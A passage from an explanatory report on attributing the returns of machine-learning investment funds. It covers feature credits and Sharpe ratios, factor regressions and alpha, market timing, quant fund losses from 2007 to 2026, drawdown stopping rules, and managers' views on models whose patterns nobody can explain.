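φ(Sharpe ratio) = [φ(μ) × σ − μ × φ(σ)] / σ²

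where μ is the portfolio's average annual return above cash and σ its volatility. If σ is 4.6% and the feature leaves it unchanged, the loss of 0.26 points lowers the Sharpe ratio by about 0.06.

The neural network had a higher Sharpe ratio than the boosted trees before trading costs (1.31 against 1.02) but a lower one after them (0.58 against 0.62), because it traded 27% of its portfolio on an average day, twice as much as the trees. The features most responsible for this drop were the latest unexplained price move and the model's prediction of the next one. A client report based on gross returns would have shown both features as improving the network's performance.

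The shortcut's correlation with sampled Shapley values, 0.76 for the trees and 0.90 for the network, is high enough to find the main contributors but not to rank features with similar credits. Liang and colleagues also found that each feature's separate effect on the Sharpe ratio correlated above 0.94 with its full Shapley value, so combinations of features mattered little to the ranking. Daul and colleagues found a different result, perhaps because Liang's 18 features are narrower and more alike in purpose than a mix of prices, accounts and sentiment.

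At most about 10% of the yearly credits were statistically significant, which leaves a manager few successes to name. After costs, 4.0% of all credits were significantly positive for the trees and 2.9% for the network, compared with about 2.5% expected by luck. Significantly negative credits were more common, at 5.4% for the trees and 6.7% for the network.

One year's credits also predicted the next year's poorly. For the net Sharpe ratio, the median year-to-year correlation was 0.31 for the trees and 0.22 for the network, and a feature's credit kept the same sign only slightly more than half the time. Credits for trading were far more stable, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.99. A manager can therefore say with some confidence which features will cause trading next year, but not which will make money.

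That was still enough to improve the portfolios. Before each year, Liang and colleagues increased the influence of features with positive credits in the previous year and reduced the influence of the others, without retraining either model. In a second version, they let the adjustments build up over the years, and in a third, they averaged the adjustments from both models.

| Version | Net Sharpe ratio, boosted trees | Net Sharpe ratio, neural network | Daily trading, neural network |
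|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.62 | 0.58 | 26.7% |
| Previous year's credits | 0.67 | 0.68 | 22.0% |
| Adjustments built up over years | 0.66 | 0.83 | 13.0% |
| Built up and averaged over both models | 0.76 | 0.78 | 16.9% |

The network's gain came from trading less. Its Sharpe ratio before costs fell from 1.31 to 1.15 in the best version. A firm might achieve much of the same gain without attribution by penalising trading more heavily in the optimiser. The trees' gain is more interesting because their trading barely changed and their Sharpe ratio before costs rose to 1.17. However, with their own credits alone, the trees' Sharpe ratio after costs rose by only about 0.05, and the result comes from one market and one set of features.

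### What to put in a quarterly report

A quarter is a very short time to judge a signal. Suppose momentum adds 1 point a year on average, with a yearly volatility of 4 points. Its expected contribution in a quarter is 0.25 points with a volatility of 2, so it will be negative in about 45% of quarters even though the signal works. The manager would need 64 years of data before the average reached twice its standard error. A paragraph that explains why momentum "worked" in the spring and "struggled" in the summer therefore mostly describes noise.

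The quarterly figures are still worth reporting because the client's money rose or fell by those amounts. The manager should show them next to a longer record and attribute the return rather than the Sharpe ratio, since a Sharpe ratio calculated over three months means very little. For the fund that beat its benchmark by 1.5 points, the report could add a table like this one below the usual Brinson table. The numbers are invented.

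| Source of active return, points | This quarter | Average quarter, past five years |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum features | +1.4 | +0.3 |
| Earnings features | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Value features | −0.5 | +0.1 |
| Limits on positions | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| **Total before trading costs** | **+1.5** | **+0.5** |
| Trading costs | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Total after trading costs** | **+1.3** | **+0.3** |

The limits have their own line because they changed the return, just as the features did. The method of Moehle and colleagues can attribute parts of the return to both in one calculation. Costs matter most in the second column, where they reduce the strategy's earnings by two-fifths. A fund that trades heavily should also divide its costs among the signals.

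Underneath, the manager could write:

The Brinson table shows where our holdings differed from the benchmark. Our model forecasts individual shares and does not choose sectors, so the table does not describe its decisions. The second table starts with the benchmark's return and attributes the rest of ours to the model's features and our limits. One quarter is too short to show whether a feature works. Even over five years, momentum's average contribution of +0.3 points could easily be luck, because the margin of error is about 0.9 points either way.

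The margin comes from the same volatility of 2 points a quarter, which gives a standard error of about 0.45 points after 20 quarters. A manager may not want to print the margin, but without it a client will read +0.3 as proof.

The fund's administrator can recompute the Brinson table from holdings and prices. Recomputing the second table requires the model that was in use each month, its data and a backtest, all of which the manager controls. Once a year, someone outside the team that built the model should therefore rerun one past quarter from the stored files. The rerun should include the choice of baseline and the grouping of features, and the manager should tell clients if either has changed since the last report.

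## Separating known factors from the rest

A client who can't rerun the manager's model can still find out how much of the fund's return came from known factors. This matters for fees, because cheap funds offer exposure to many of those factors. One method needs only the fund's returns, and another needs its holdings.

### Two ways to measure exposure

For the returns method, an analyst lines up the fund's monthly returns above cash with the returns of each factor in the same months. The momentum factor's return, for instance, is usually that of a portfolio that buys recent winners and sells recent losers short. The economist Kenneth French publishes the most widely used series free of charge. The analyst then fits this regression:

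rₜ = α + β₁f₁ₜ + β₂f₂ₜ + … + eₜ

Here rₜ is the fund's return above cash in month t, each f is a factor's return, each β is the fund's exposure to that factor, and eₜ is the part of that month's return the formula doesn't account for. The software chooses the α and βs that make the sum of the squared eₜ as small as possible.

Regressing a fund's returns on known factors works however the fund picks its shares. *Autonomous Market Intelligence* (2026) regressed the returns of an AI agent's 20 top-ranked large American companies on six factors. The exposure to value was −0.64, so the agent's picks behaved like expensive growth shares.

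The holdings method gives every share a score on each factor, such as how many standard deviations cheaper it is than the average share. The fund's exposure to a factor on a given day is the sum of each holding's weight times its score. A second regression, across all shares on that day, estimates each factor's return. Exposure times factor return gives the factor's contribution, and the remainder is the part of the fund's return that these contributions don't explain.

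| | Returns method | Holdings method |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The fund's past returns and published factor returns | Positions on every date, scores for every share, and usually a commercial risk model |
| Who can do it | Anyone with the track record | The manager, the administrator, or a client or regulator who can obtain the positions |
| Result | Average exposure over the period | Exposure on each date |
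| Main weakness | Misses changes in exposure | Misses trades between the recorded dates |

An analyst who has the holdings can also test how the portfolio would have performed without the exposures. *AlphaLedger* (2026) did this for a 40-share Chinese portfolio chosen with automatically discovered signals. At each rebalancing, the researchers changed the portfolio as little as possible while matching the market's exposure to five styles in a commercial risk model. The return fell but stayed positive and ahead of the market. This test is more convincing than subtracting factor returns afterwards because it simulates a portfolio that someone could have held.

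### What the split means

Suppose a fund earned an average of 9% a year above cash over ten years, and a regression gives these exposures.

| Source | Exposure | Factor return, % per year | Contribution, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.2 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Momentum | 0.5 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Value | −0.3 | 2 | −0.6 |
| **Factors together** | | | **4.0** |
| **Alpha** | | | **5.0** |

The client may conclude that a fixed mix of the three factors would have earned 4 of the 9 points, before trading costs. A high fee for those 4 points would be hard to justify.

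The client can't conclude from the exposure of 0.5 that the model uses momentum. A model that follows analysts' upgrades could have the same exposure, because upgrades often come after a price rise. The client also can't treat the 5 points of alpha as a measure of skill. If the returns the factors don't explain have a volatility of 10% a year, the standard error of alpha after ten years is about 3.2 points, so the true alpha could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 11 points.

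Alpha also depends on which factors the analyst includes. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues built two boosted-tree portfolios, the weaker of which earned 9.3% a year. Its alpha was 5.0% and statistically significant when measured against six common factors (market, size, value, profitability, investment and momentum), but 3.2% and not statistically significant when measured against a competing set of five.

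Portfolios chosen without skill can still show an alpha. *Which Portfolios?* (2026) drew portfolios at random, after excluding the smallest companies, and measured the average size of their alphas. For portfolios weighted by company size, the six-factor list left 17 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) unexplained, and the five-factor list left 145. For equally weighted portfolios, the six-factor list left 37 and the five-factor list left 43, while the market factor alone left 29, less than either list.

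If the list of factors omits a known source of return, that return is counted as alpha. *Interpretable Factor Decomposition for Decision Intelligence in Large-Scale Financial Markets* (2026) describes a boosted-tree portfolio of Chinese shares that earned 2.38% a month, of which 2.31 percentage points were alpha against four standard factors. But according to SHAP, a large role was played by share turnover (how heavily investors trade a share), a well-known predictor that the four factors leave out. A simple portfolio sorted on turnover earned 0.73% a month, so adding turnover to the factors would probably reduce the alpha without eliminating it.

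### When the fund changes its exposures

The regression assumes that each exposure stays fixed. If a factor gains 1% in half of all months and loses 1% in the rest, a fund that is long the factor in every month it gains and short in every month it loses earns 1% every month. Because the fund's return doesn't vary with the factor's, the regression gives an exposure of zero and an alpha of 1% a month, even though the fund holds only the factor and its entire return comes from timing.

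A risk committee that relied on this regression would wrongly conclude that the fund had no exposure to the factor. In any given month, a 5% move in the factor would move the fund up or down by 5%.

With the exposures for each month, xₜ, the analyst can separate timing from steady exposure:

average of xₜfₜ = (average x × average f) + covariance of x and f

The first term is what the fund would have earned by holding its average exposure throughout. The second is positive if the fund held more of the factor before the factor did well. In the example, the first term is zero and the second is 1%. *Bayesian Parametric Portfolio Policies* (2026) applies this split to a strategy that beat the market by 7.05 points before trading costs. Steady factor exposure earned 4.97 of those points and timing earned 2.08. A rival strategy that used the same predictors earned only 0.98 points from timing, which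 could easily have been luck.

Analysts who don't know the monthly exposures often use *rolling windows*, rerunning the regression on, for example, the latest 36 months. This reveals slow changes, such as a fund's drift from cheap shares to expensive ones over five years, but it can't track the fund above, which switches too quickly. Shorter windows react faster but give noisier estimates. If the factor's volatility is 3% a month and the misses' volatility is 2%, the standard error of the exposure is about 0.11 with 36 months of data and 0.19 with 12.

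Calculating exposures from holdings solves the problem if the records are frequent enough, but many managers won't release daily positions. The two methods will also give this fund different alphas, because the holdings method counts the 1% a month as factor return and leaves an alpha of zero. The manager should report timing on its own line, so that a client doesn't mistake it for share selection or overlook it.

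A *conditional model* lets the exposures depend on something observable, such as last month's volatility. In *Internet Appendix to Machine Learning versus Economic Restrictions*, Avramov, Cheng and Metzker fitted one to a neural network's long-short portfolio of American shares. With fixed exposures, the portfolio's market exposure was −0.20. In the conditional model, it was +0.29 after months when investor sentiment, market volatility and illiquidity were all low, and about −0.31 after months when volatility and illiquidity were high. The conditional model explained 61% of the portfolio's monthly variation, compared with 52% for the model with fixed exposures.

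That model had 24 exposures instead of six, and only five of the 18 extra terms were statistically significant. An analyst who tries enough conditions will find some that fit by chance. A conditional model also still misses changes in exposure that its conditions don't track.

A surprising return does not necessarily come from market timing. *End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) compared two kinds of neural network that trade futures. In share-index futures, most of one network's return came from ordinary exposure to the benchmark, while the other had a significant alpha. Direct tests found no significant market timing.

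### How much of a machine-learning return factors explain

Avramov, Cheng and Metzker provide the most detailed evidence. Their network forecasts returns for American shares, and the portfolio buys the 10% with the highest forecasts and sells short the 10% with the lowest. The table gives the portfolio's average returns and its alphas against the six common factors from 1987 to 2017, in per cent per month before trading costs.

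| Shares included | Return, equal weights | Alpha, equal weights | Return, weighted by size | Alpha, weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.47 | 2.24 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Without the smallest companies (microcaps) | 1.24 | 0.35 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| Only companies with a credit rating | 1.37 | 0.65 | 1.06 | 0.51 |
| Without companies near a downgrade | 0.67 | −0.03 | 0.79 | 0.30 |

The six factors explain less than a tenth of the return in an equal-weighted portfolio of all shares, but almost three-quarters when microcaps are excluded. Most of the alpha therefore came from tiny companies, where a large fund could invest very little before its own trades moved the price.

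Two details qualify this result. The network in the table was trained on all shares, including microcaps. When Avramov and colleagues trained it only on larger companies, the equal-weighted alpha in those companies rose from 0.35 to 0.66. The last row excludes companies starting 12 months before a downgrade, when no investor could have known one was coming, so it helps to show where the profits came from but doesn't describe a usable strategy.

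The published paper, *Machine Learning vs. Economic Restrictions*, adds that profits were higher when markets were volatile or hard to trade in, and that trading costs reduced them further. It also finds that the signals remained profitable in long positions and in recent years. According to CUHK Business School's *The Limitations of Using Artificial Intelligence to Pick Stocks*, the best method earned 3.56% a month with microcaps excluded during several major downturns, when the market lost 6.91%.

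Shorting shares that are expensive to borrow can also produce profits that exist only on paper. Short sellers must pay a fee to borrow shares, and factor regressions usually ignore it. Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2023) examined 162 published return patterns, which many machine-learning models draw on. The average long-short return was 0.15% a month before borrowing fees and −0.02% after them. Leaving out the 12% of observations with high fees removed the profit even before fees. Avramov and colleagues' network was less vulnerable because, in the size-weighted portfolio of all shares, 0.85 of the 0.99 points of alpha came from the shares it bought.

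Later studies differ on how much survives. *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, by Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov, tested nine strategies from 2005 to 2021, subtracting trading costs and allowing each model only the signals already published at the time. Performance was about 57% lower on average than in a typical backtest, and most strategies had a lower Sharpe ratio than the market. Even so, five of the nine kept a significant alpha after costs. One earned 1.26% a month beyond the six factors, though a client should discount that figure because it comes from one of the best of the nine strategies tested.

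The restriction to published signals was the most damaging of the three. Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) avoided the same hindsight by giving their models a broad set of data from company accounts instead of predictors that later became famous. Their strategies still made money, but significantly less than earlier studies had reported. A backtest that uses today's list of signals in 1990 may therefore show an alpha that no fund could have earned.

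Factor content also varies widely between models. *FactorBench* (2026) tested automatically discovered signals and found that many lost much of their predictive power after controlling for known exposures, while others kept nearly all of it. Newer methods that use language models showed no consistent advantage over older ones. In the two daily strategies of Liang and colleagues, alpha after costs but before any adjustment was only 1.19% a year for the boosted trees and 1.12% for the neural network, and neither figure was statistically significant.

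### Curved terms in commercial risk models

A factor regression assumes a straight-line relationship, so doubling a share's score doubles the expected effect. Providers of commercial risk models have long known that this doesn't always fit. MSCI's Barra models, which many funds use for the holdings method, include a factor called *non-linear size*. It is the cube of a company's size score, minus whatever a straight line in size already explains. The factor mainly separates mid-sized companies from the largest and the smallest. Without it, a fund that favours mid-sized companies could have zero exposure to the ordinary size factor, and the risk model would count the effect of that preference as alpha.

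Terms like this capture a nonlinear effect of one feature but not the interactions between features, which were what earned money in the study by Daul and colleagues. A machine-learning fund can therefore show a large unexplained remainder in a commercial risk model simply because the risk model has no term for what the fund does.

A provider could probably shrink the unexplained remainder by training its own machine-learning model on the existing scores and adding the output as another factor, but that part of the explanation would also be a black box.

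### Skill, an unnamed risk or noise

Luck is the easiest explanation to test when there are many strategies to compare. *What Useful Alphas?* (Chen and Welch, 2026) examines about 200 published signals. Their median long-short return was 48 basis points a month across all shares up to 2005, but only 7 since then outside microcaps. The paper computes each signal's t-statistic, which is its average return divided by its standard error. If every signal were worthless, luck alone would give these t-statistics a variance of about 1. The actual variance was 1.09, so the share of the spread that luck can't explain is 1 − 1/1.09, or about 8%. Shrinking the returns accordingly reduced the best signal's return from 66 basis points a month to 6.

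An allocator with the records of 200 funds could apply the same formula to their alphas, but would have to allow for funds that hold the same shares, since chance affects their returns in similar ways. Chen and Welch don't extend their verdict to machine-learning combinations of signals, and they note that strategies that change over time are harder to assess.

An unnamed risk is harder to rule out. One test is to compare the fund's monthly misses with those of similar funds. If the misses coincide, the funds probably share an exposure that the regression lacks. Another test is to calculate alpha separately for the large, easily traded shares. If it disappears there, the client may have been earning a reward for holding shares that the fund couldn't sell quickly in a crisis. A client who might need the money back at short notice should value that reward less.

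Neither test detects a risk that has not yet caused losses. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes earns a steady premium in calm years, and that premium appears as alpha in the regression until the first crash.

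## Explaining a loss and deciding whether to keep the model running

In March, the fund with the short position in electricity company A did 5 points worse than its benchmark, mostly because of its tilt to cheap shares. The client now knows what caused most of the shortfall, but not whether the model has stopped working, which matters more for April.

A bad month has six common explanations: a fault in the data or code, high trading costs, a factor reversal, forced selling by similar funds, a change in how features relate to returns, and bad luck. Checking them in that order makes sense because the early ones are quick to test and a fault keeps causing losses until someone fixes it.

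### The order of investigation

To look for a fault, an analyst compares the positions the fund held with those it should have held. Rerunning the same code on the same data would reproduce any bug, so the comparison needs a separately written simulator and a fresh copy of the data. Mismatched positions point to a fault. So does a loss that began on the day of a software release, or one that comes mostly from shares with out-of-date prices. An analyst from outside the team may also catch a fault that its author has concealed.

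In the early 1990s, Renaissance Technologies, an American quantitative firm, had a share-trading simulator that made money while its live system consistently lost it. In Goldman Sachs' *A conversation with Renaissance Technologies CEO Peter Brown* (2023), Brown recalls asking his colleagues how they would ensure the two gave the same answers. They said they would read the code very carefully. Brown and his colleague Bob Mercer rewrote the whole system.

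To measure trading costs, the analyst calculates what the fund would have earned if every order had gone through at the price when the model made its decision. If that hypothetical portfolio lost 1% and the real one lost 3%, trading costs account for 2 percentage points of the loss, and the forecasts are not the main problem. Trading costs can jump when markets are under stress. Some of the short-horizon features that Liang and colleagues studied caused heavy trading, particularly in certain periods of stress.

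To check for a factor reversal, the analyst looks at the month's factor contributions from the holdings method. If the tilt to cheap shares explains most of the loss and the client knew about it, the loss came from a risk the fund had disclosed.

Forced selling is harder to see from inside one fund. When a fund has to raise cash, it sells the shares it owns and buys back the ones it has shorted, which moves prices against every other fund with similar positions. The signs are heavy trading without company news, shares held long falling on the same days that shorted shares rise, and losses at other quantitative funds but not at firms where people pick the shares. Prices should also recover when the selling stops, which is the most convincing sign, but the fund has to decide whether to hold or sell before then.

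If the relation between features and returns has changed, the model's forecasts should no longer correlate with later returns as they did before. Suppose the monthly correlation between forecasts and returns across the fund's shares has averaged 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the average dropped to zero, the analyst would need about 44 months of data to establish the drop at two standard errors. Other evidence sometimes appears sooner, such as features far outside the range of the training data, or a new market rule that removes the reason a pattern existed.

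Analysts can infer bad luck only by elimination. If the other five checks find nothing, all the analyst can do is ask whether a working model would occasionally produce a loss this large.

### How often a working model loses money

If returns follow the normal distribution (the bell curve) and are independent over time, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio S falls behind cash over T years with probability

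Φ(−S√T)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| True Sharpe ratio | Loss over a month | Over a year | Over two years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 31% | 24% | 13% |
| 1 | 39% | 16% | 8% | 1% |
| 2 | 28% | 2% | 0.2% | Below 0.1% |

A fund with a Sharpe ratio of 1, which is a good result, still has an 82% chance of at least one losing year in ten. Real returns have more extreme months than a bell curve predicts, and bad months tend to cluster, so very large losses are more common than this figure implies.

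A good record takes as long to interpret as a bad one. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio measured over T years is roughly 1/√T, so a measured ratio of S takes about 4/S² years to be two standard errors from zero. That is four years for a ratio of 1 and sixteen for 0.5. A strategy whose true ratio is 1 has only an even chance of passing this test after four years, because its measured ratio is as likely to be below 1 as above it. After nine years, the chance is 84%.

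The risk committee wants the reverse calculation, the chance that the model has failed given the loss. Suppose a fund with a volatility of 10% a year is expected to beat cash by 10% a year if its model works and to match cash if the model has failed. The committee puts the chance of failure at 10%, and then the fund loses 10% in a year. The loss is two standard deviations below expectation for a working model and one below for a failed one, so it is about 4.5 times as likely under failure. The odds of failure rise from 1:9 to 4.5:9, a probability of 33%. A loss of 6% in one month would raise the probability only from 10% to 17%.

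When a client calls about a losing month, a manager who has ruled out a fault often doesn't know whether the model has failed, and more analysis of that month won't settle the question.

### When a manager says it was luck

After 2020, Renaissance argued to clients that its losses were a matter of luck. Its largest fund for outsiders, the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund (RIEF), lost 19% that year, and two others lost 31% and 32%, according to Bloomberg's *Renaissance Clients Pull Out After Firm’s Rotten Run of Results*. Medallion, its fund for employees and a few others, gained 76%.

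In its letter, the firm put the chance of such a year at 1% or lower for each fund. It compared the result to getting five heads in a row somewhere in ten thousand coin flips, and said that track records as long as its own were reasonably likely to include at least one year this bad. This account of the letter comes from a Wall Street Journal article that a forum user reposted in aqtrader's thread *one of the industry’s best performing hedge fund firms, is down 13.4%* (2021).

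The principle is right, but the coin comparison overstates it. Five heads in a row are practically certain to turn up in ten thousand flips, while a 1-in-100 year has only about a 14% chance of occurring at least once in 15 years. Three funds give more opportunities for such a year, but not three times as many when the funds fall together.

The argument also applies equally well to a broken model. Andrew Sterge, who ran another trading firm, told the Journal that the funds seemed to have taken large exposures to risk factors that kept losing them money, and that the letter didn't say whether this was deliberate. He was in effect asking for the result of the factor check in the sequence above.

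Renaissance had given a more specific cause in September 2020, when it told clients that it had hedged too little during the March crash and too much during the rebound, because its models had "overcompensated" for the first problem. In April it had said that it was looking for ways to improve its beta models, which estimate how strongly the funds move with the market. This explanation is more useful because a client can later ask whether the firm fixed the models. Between December and early February, clients asked for at least $5 billion back.

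### August 2007

The best-studied loss in quantitative investing began on Monday 6 August 2007. Within days, Renaissance told investors that a key fund had lost 8.7% so far that month. One fund at Highbridge Capital was down 18%, and the Goldman Sachs Global Equity Opportunities Fund lost more than 30% in a week. Most of the losses were at market-neutral funds, which balance long and short positions so that moves in the whole market roughly cancel out.

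Analysts at investment banks, some as early as 9 August, blamed funds that were cutting their borrowing. Goldman Sachs' asset-management arm wrote that no one could have forecast the extent of the cuts.

Khandani and Lo, in *What happened to the quants in August 2007?*, later tried to reconstruct events without access to any fund's positions. They used about 1,500 American companies to simulate portfolios based on five well-known value and momentum measures. They also simulated a fast strategy that buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen. The value portfolios had been declining steadily since July. The simulated losses pointed to two bursts of selling, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m. on 1 August and from the opening until 1 p.m. on 6 August. The fast strategy lost heavily in the week of 6 August but made money before and after, which suggests a temporary disruption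 rather than a pattern that had stopped working.

Their explanation is that one or more large funds sold in a hurry, probably to raise cash or reduce borrowing. The sales caused losses at funds with similar portfolios, whose rules for limiting losses then made them sell too. From 8 August, traders who normally absorb such selling also withdrew. On 10 August the strategies rebounded sharply.

Khandani and Lo call all this speculative and based solely on indirect evidence. They had earlier written that some of the professionals involved knew what had happened, but they came to think that even those people may not have fully understood it. If so, a manager answering a client's questions on 8 August could have described the fund's losses accurately without knowing their cause.

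### The losses of 2025 and 2026

In summer 2025 the losses built up slowly. Goldman Sachs' prime services unit, which lends to hedge funds and can see some of their trading, estimated that quantitative equity funds lost 4.2% from June to late July, while US stocks rose about 8%. RIEF fell 5.1% in July, according to Hedgeweek (2025). Some commentators blamed short positions, but fuller explanations were scarce.

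One came three months later. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025’s Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) found that profitable shares and recent winners had done badly while heavily shorted shares had risen. Several factors moved nearly twice as much as MSCI's risk model had forecast, or more. Factors also interacted, so shares that were both heavily shorted and volatile rose more than the model's separate effects for the two would predict. Similar gaps appeared for the other factors MSCI examined.

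A fund that was short these shares would have lost money on each factor and again on the combination. A standard factor report puts the loss from the combination in the unexplained remainder, where a risk committee could easily mistake it for bad share selection by the fund's model. MSCI also found signs that funds were reducing crowded positions, but it had no data on individual funds' holdings and describes its account only as plausible.

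Renaissance's RIEF lost 14.39% in October 2025 and its Institutional Diversified Alpha fund lost 15.6%, Institutional Investor reported. The firm declined to comment. Popular momentum trades had reversed early in the month, but most systematic funds ended it flat, according to Goldman Sachs figures quoted by InvestmentNews. The reversal alone therefore can't explain Renaissance's losses, and something particular to its positions must have contributed.

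RIEF gained 12.65% in November, according to *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025). It was still down 3.6% over October and November combined, so a client who left at the end of October lost about four times as much as one who stayed. The rebound suggests that temporary price pressure caused much of the fall. *Renaissance Reconsiders Its “Ignore the Noise” Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, links the swings to meme stocks, shares that small investors bid up together through social media. It also says that the firm was exploring changes to parts of its models, so Renaissance apparently did not dismiss the swings as luck.

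Renaissance's two largest funds were each down roughly 4% by 9 January 2026, according to Briefly's *Renaissance, Schonfeld, and Engineers Gate stung in a shaky start for quants* (2026). A much smaller fund at Hong Kong's Jupiter Research Capital was down under 7.5% in the first days of that July and about 43% by the 24th, according to Hedgeweek's *Jupiter quant hedge fund tumbles more than 40% amid AI-driven market sell-off*.

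In October 2026 an index of market-neutral funds lost 2.48%, its worst October on record. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* attributes losses on share portfolios to crowded AI investments, a reversal in momentum and managers cutting risk. These are early accounts, and the 2007 and 2025 episodes suggest the details will change. RIEF gained 6% that month, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

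Chinese funds had some of the largest headline losses, which show why the factor check comes before judging the model. Quantitative funds tied to the CSI 1000, an index of smaller companies, fell 16.7% in October 2026. But the market also fell heavily. Across the six types of long-only strategy in Hedgeweek's *China quant hedge funds suffer double-digit losses in October tech rout*, the largest shortfall against a benchmark was 4.4 percentage points. Products linked to the CSI 2000, another small-company index, were still 18.5 points ahead of their benchmark for the year.

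### Rules fixed in advance

Before any loss occurs, a fund can decide when it will reduce its use of a model or stop it. The simplest rule sets a maximum drawdown, for example "stop trading if the fund falls 15% from its peak". Clients can read the rule before they invest, overseers can check that the manager followed it, and nobody has to debate it during a crisis.

Any such limit will sometimes stop a working model and will take time to stop a failed one. With the same assumptions as before, the average time before a strategy first falls by d from a peak is

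(1 / 2S²) × (eᵏ − 1 − k), where k = 2Sd/σ

Here σ is the yearly volatility, and returns are measured in excess of cash, without compounding. For a failed model with a Sharpe ratio of zero, the formula becomes (d/σ)². The table uses a volatility of 10%.

| Stop after a fall of | Average wait, Sharpe ratio 1 | Average wait, Sharpe ratio 0.5 | Average wait, failed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
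| 15% | 8.0 years | 4.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 24.8 years | 8.8 years | 4.0 years |

A 10% drawdown limit stops a good model after about two years on average, which makes it nearly useless as a test. A 20% limit rarely stops a good model but leaves a failed one running for four years. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, no limit in the table distinguishes well between good and failed models. A drawdown limit is therefore better for capping the client's losses than for testing whether the model works.

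Fixed rules also cause trouble when many funds have similar ones. Khandani and Lo think the losses spread this way in 2007, and a fund that sold everything on 9 August would have missed the next day's rebound. The same mechanism operated in autumn 2026. Volatility-control funds, which must cut their holdings when prices swing more, had sold about $400 billion of shares since mid-October, according to Hedgeweek's *Quantitative funds struggle to navigate heightened equity market volatility*.

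A fund's clients can also decide to withdraw their money after a loss. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses as October selloff extends* reports that the hedge fund firm Millennium was withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers after they lost money. A manager who wants to wait for a recovery needs clients who have agreed to stay invested.

### Judgement during the loss

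Brown's interview with Goldman Sachs is a rare inside account of decisions made during a loss. In March 2000, as the dotcom bubble burst, Renaissance's head of risk control worried about the firm's large positions in internet shares. Brown told him that the computer knew what it was doing. Several days of large losses followed, and Brown offered to resign.

In August 2007 Brown again wanted to trust the model. Its forecasts were larger than any he had seen, and he concluded that other funds were selling similar positions and pushing prices to absurd levels. The firm's founder, Jim Simons, and the head of risk control wanted to reduce the firm's positions, and Mercer didn't object. They kept cutting, though more slowly because of Brown, until prices rebounded sharply.

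Brown made the same judgement in 2000, when it was wrong, and in 2007, when it was right. A very large forecast could mean that forced sellers have distorted prices, or that the model has misunderstood a lasting change. Two cases are not enough to show whether human intervention helps on average. Brown's lesson from 2007 was that a fund should keep enough money in reserve to hold its positions through a loss. It has to do this before the loss, because a fund that has borrowed heavily may have to sell even if its judgement is good.

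Renaissance's stated principle is not to interfere with its trading systems, except on rare occasions when it thinks the model underestimates the risk of world events. A client might reasonably ask who decides when to intervene.

The two approaches work better together. The fund could agree in advance that a 10% drawdown triggers a cut to half size and all six checks within, say, five working days. If the checks find a fault, the fund stops the model until someone fixes the fault. If they point to forced selling, the fund stays at half size as long as its reserves allow. If they find nothing, a named committee decides and writes down its reasons before it knows the outcome. The rule should also specify the conditions for returning to full size, because a fund that stays at half size may recover from a loss only half as fast as it fell.

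Even when the cause of a loss is unknown, the manager can still tell the client which explanations the checks have ruled out, how often a working model would lose this much, and at what point the fund will stop running the model.

### Waiting without an economic reason

Cliff Asness, founder of the quantitative manager AQR, has admitted that his firm uses some patterns its researchers can't explain. He said this had been easier during a very good period and would probably be "a little harder to explain" to investors in a bad one, but that using the patterns was clearly worth it. Martin Lueck, co-founder of the hedge fund firm Aspect Capital, takes the opposite view in the Financial Times article *Quant pioneer Martin Lueck warns against handing over trading to AI*. He won't endorse positions he can't explain and wants "some kind of hypothesis" behind them.

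An economic reason for a strategy helps during a loss because it gives the manager something to check besides returns. For an unexplained pattern, the main evidence is the track record, which the loss has weakened. Suppose a fund buys cheap shares because it believes that investors overreact to bad news. If the shares fall further while the companies' profits hold up, they become cheaper relative to profits, and the argument for owning them gets stronger. The reason also implies what would end the strategy, such as profits falling as far as prices.

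In the earlier calculation, a committee that put the chance of failure at 10% before a 10% yearly loss should put it at 33% afterwards. Without an economic reason for the pattern, the committee might have started at 40%, since the pattern could have been a coincidence in the data from the start. The same loss would then raise its estimate to 75%. The committee could defend waiting at 33% but would struggle to at 75%, even though the fund's record is the same in both cases.

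The starting figures are a matter of judgement. An economic story can also make a manager too patient, because a plausible one can justify almost any amount of waiting if the manager never says what would disprove it. After the losses of 2020, many quantitative firms blamed unusual volatility or the long weakness of cheap shares and assumed that markets would return to normal.

Asness may still be right that the unexplained patterns are worth using. Over many years, a better average return could make up for stopping a few models too early. But a manager who can't explain the patterns has less to say in a drawdown, and so has more need for a small position, a live record that began after training ended, and a stopping rule that clients accepted beforehand.

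## Choosing between a simple model and one nobody can fully explain

Requiring an economic reason for every strategy helps a manager during a loss but may reduce returns. Asness and Lueck have both publicly explained how they weigh this trade-off.

### How AQR changed its mind

AQR did not use machine learning in 2016. Asness expected it to dominate high-frequency trading, where a firm has "a ton of data" and can repeat the same experiment many times, according to Bloomberg's *AQR’s Asness Says Machine Learning Won’t Replace Stock-Pickers* (2016). He thought machine learning would find only patterns that don't repeat when used to choose companies to own.

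AQR's *Factor/Style Investing* says that the firm tested a pattern by looking for strong evidence from other periods, countries and asset classes, together with "an economic story that makes sense". Risk.net's *AQR’s Cliff Asness* reports that Asness told a New York conference that machine learning worried him where data were limited. He also said that AQR's younger and older researchers were split over it.

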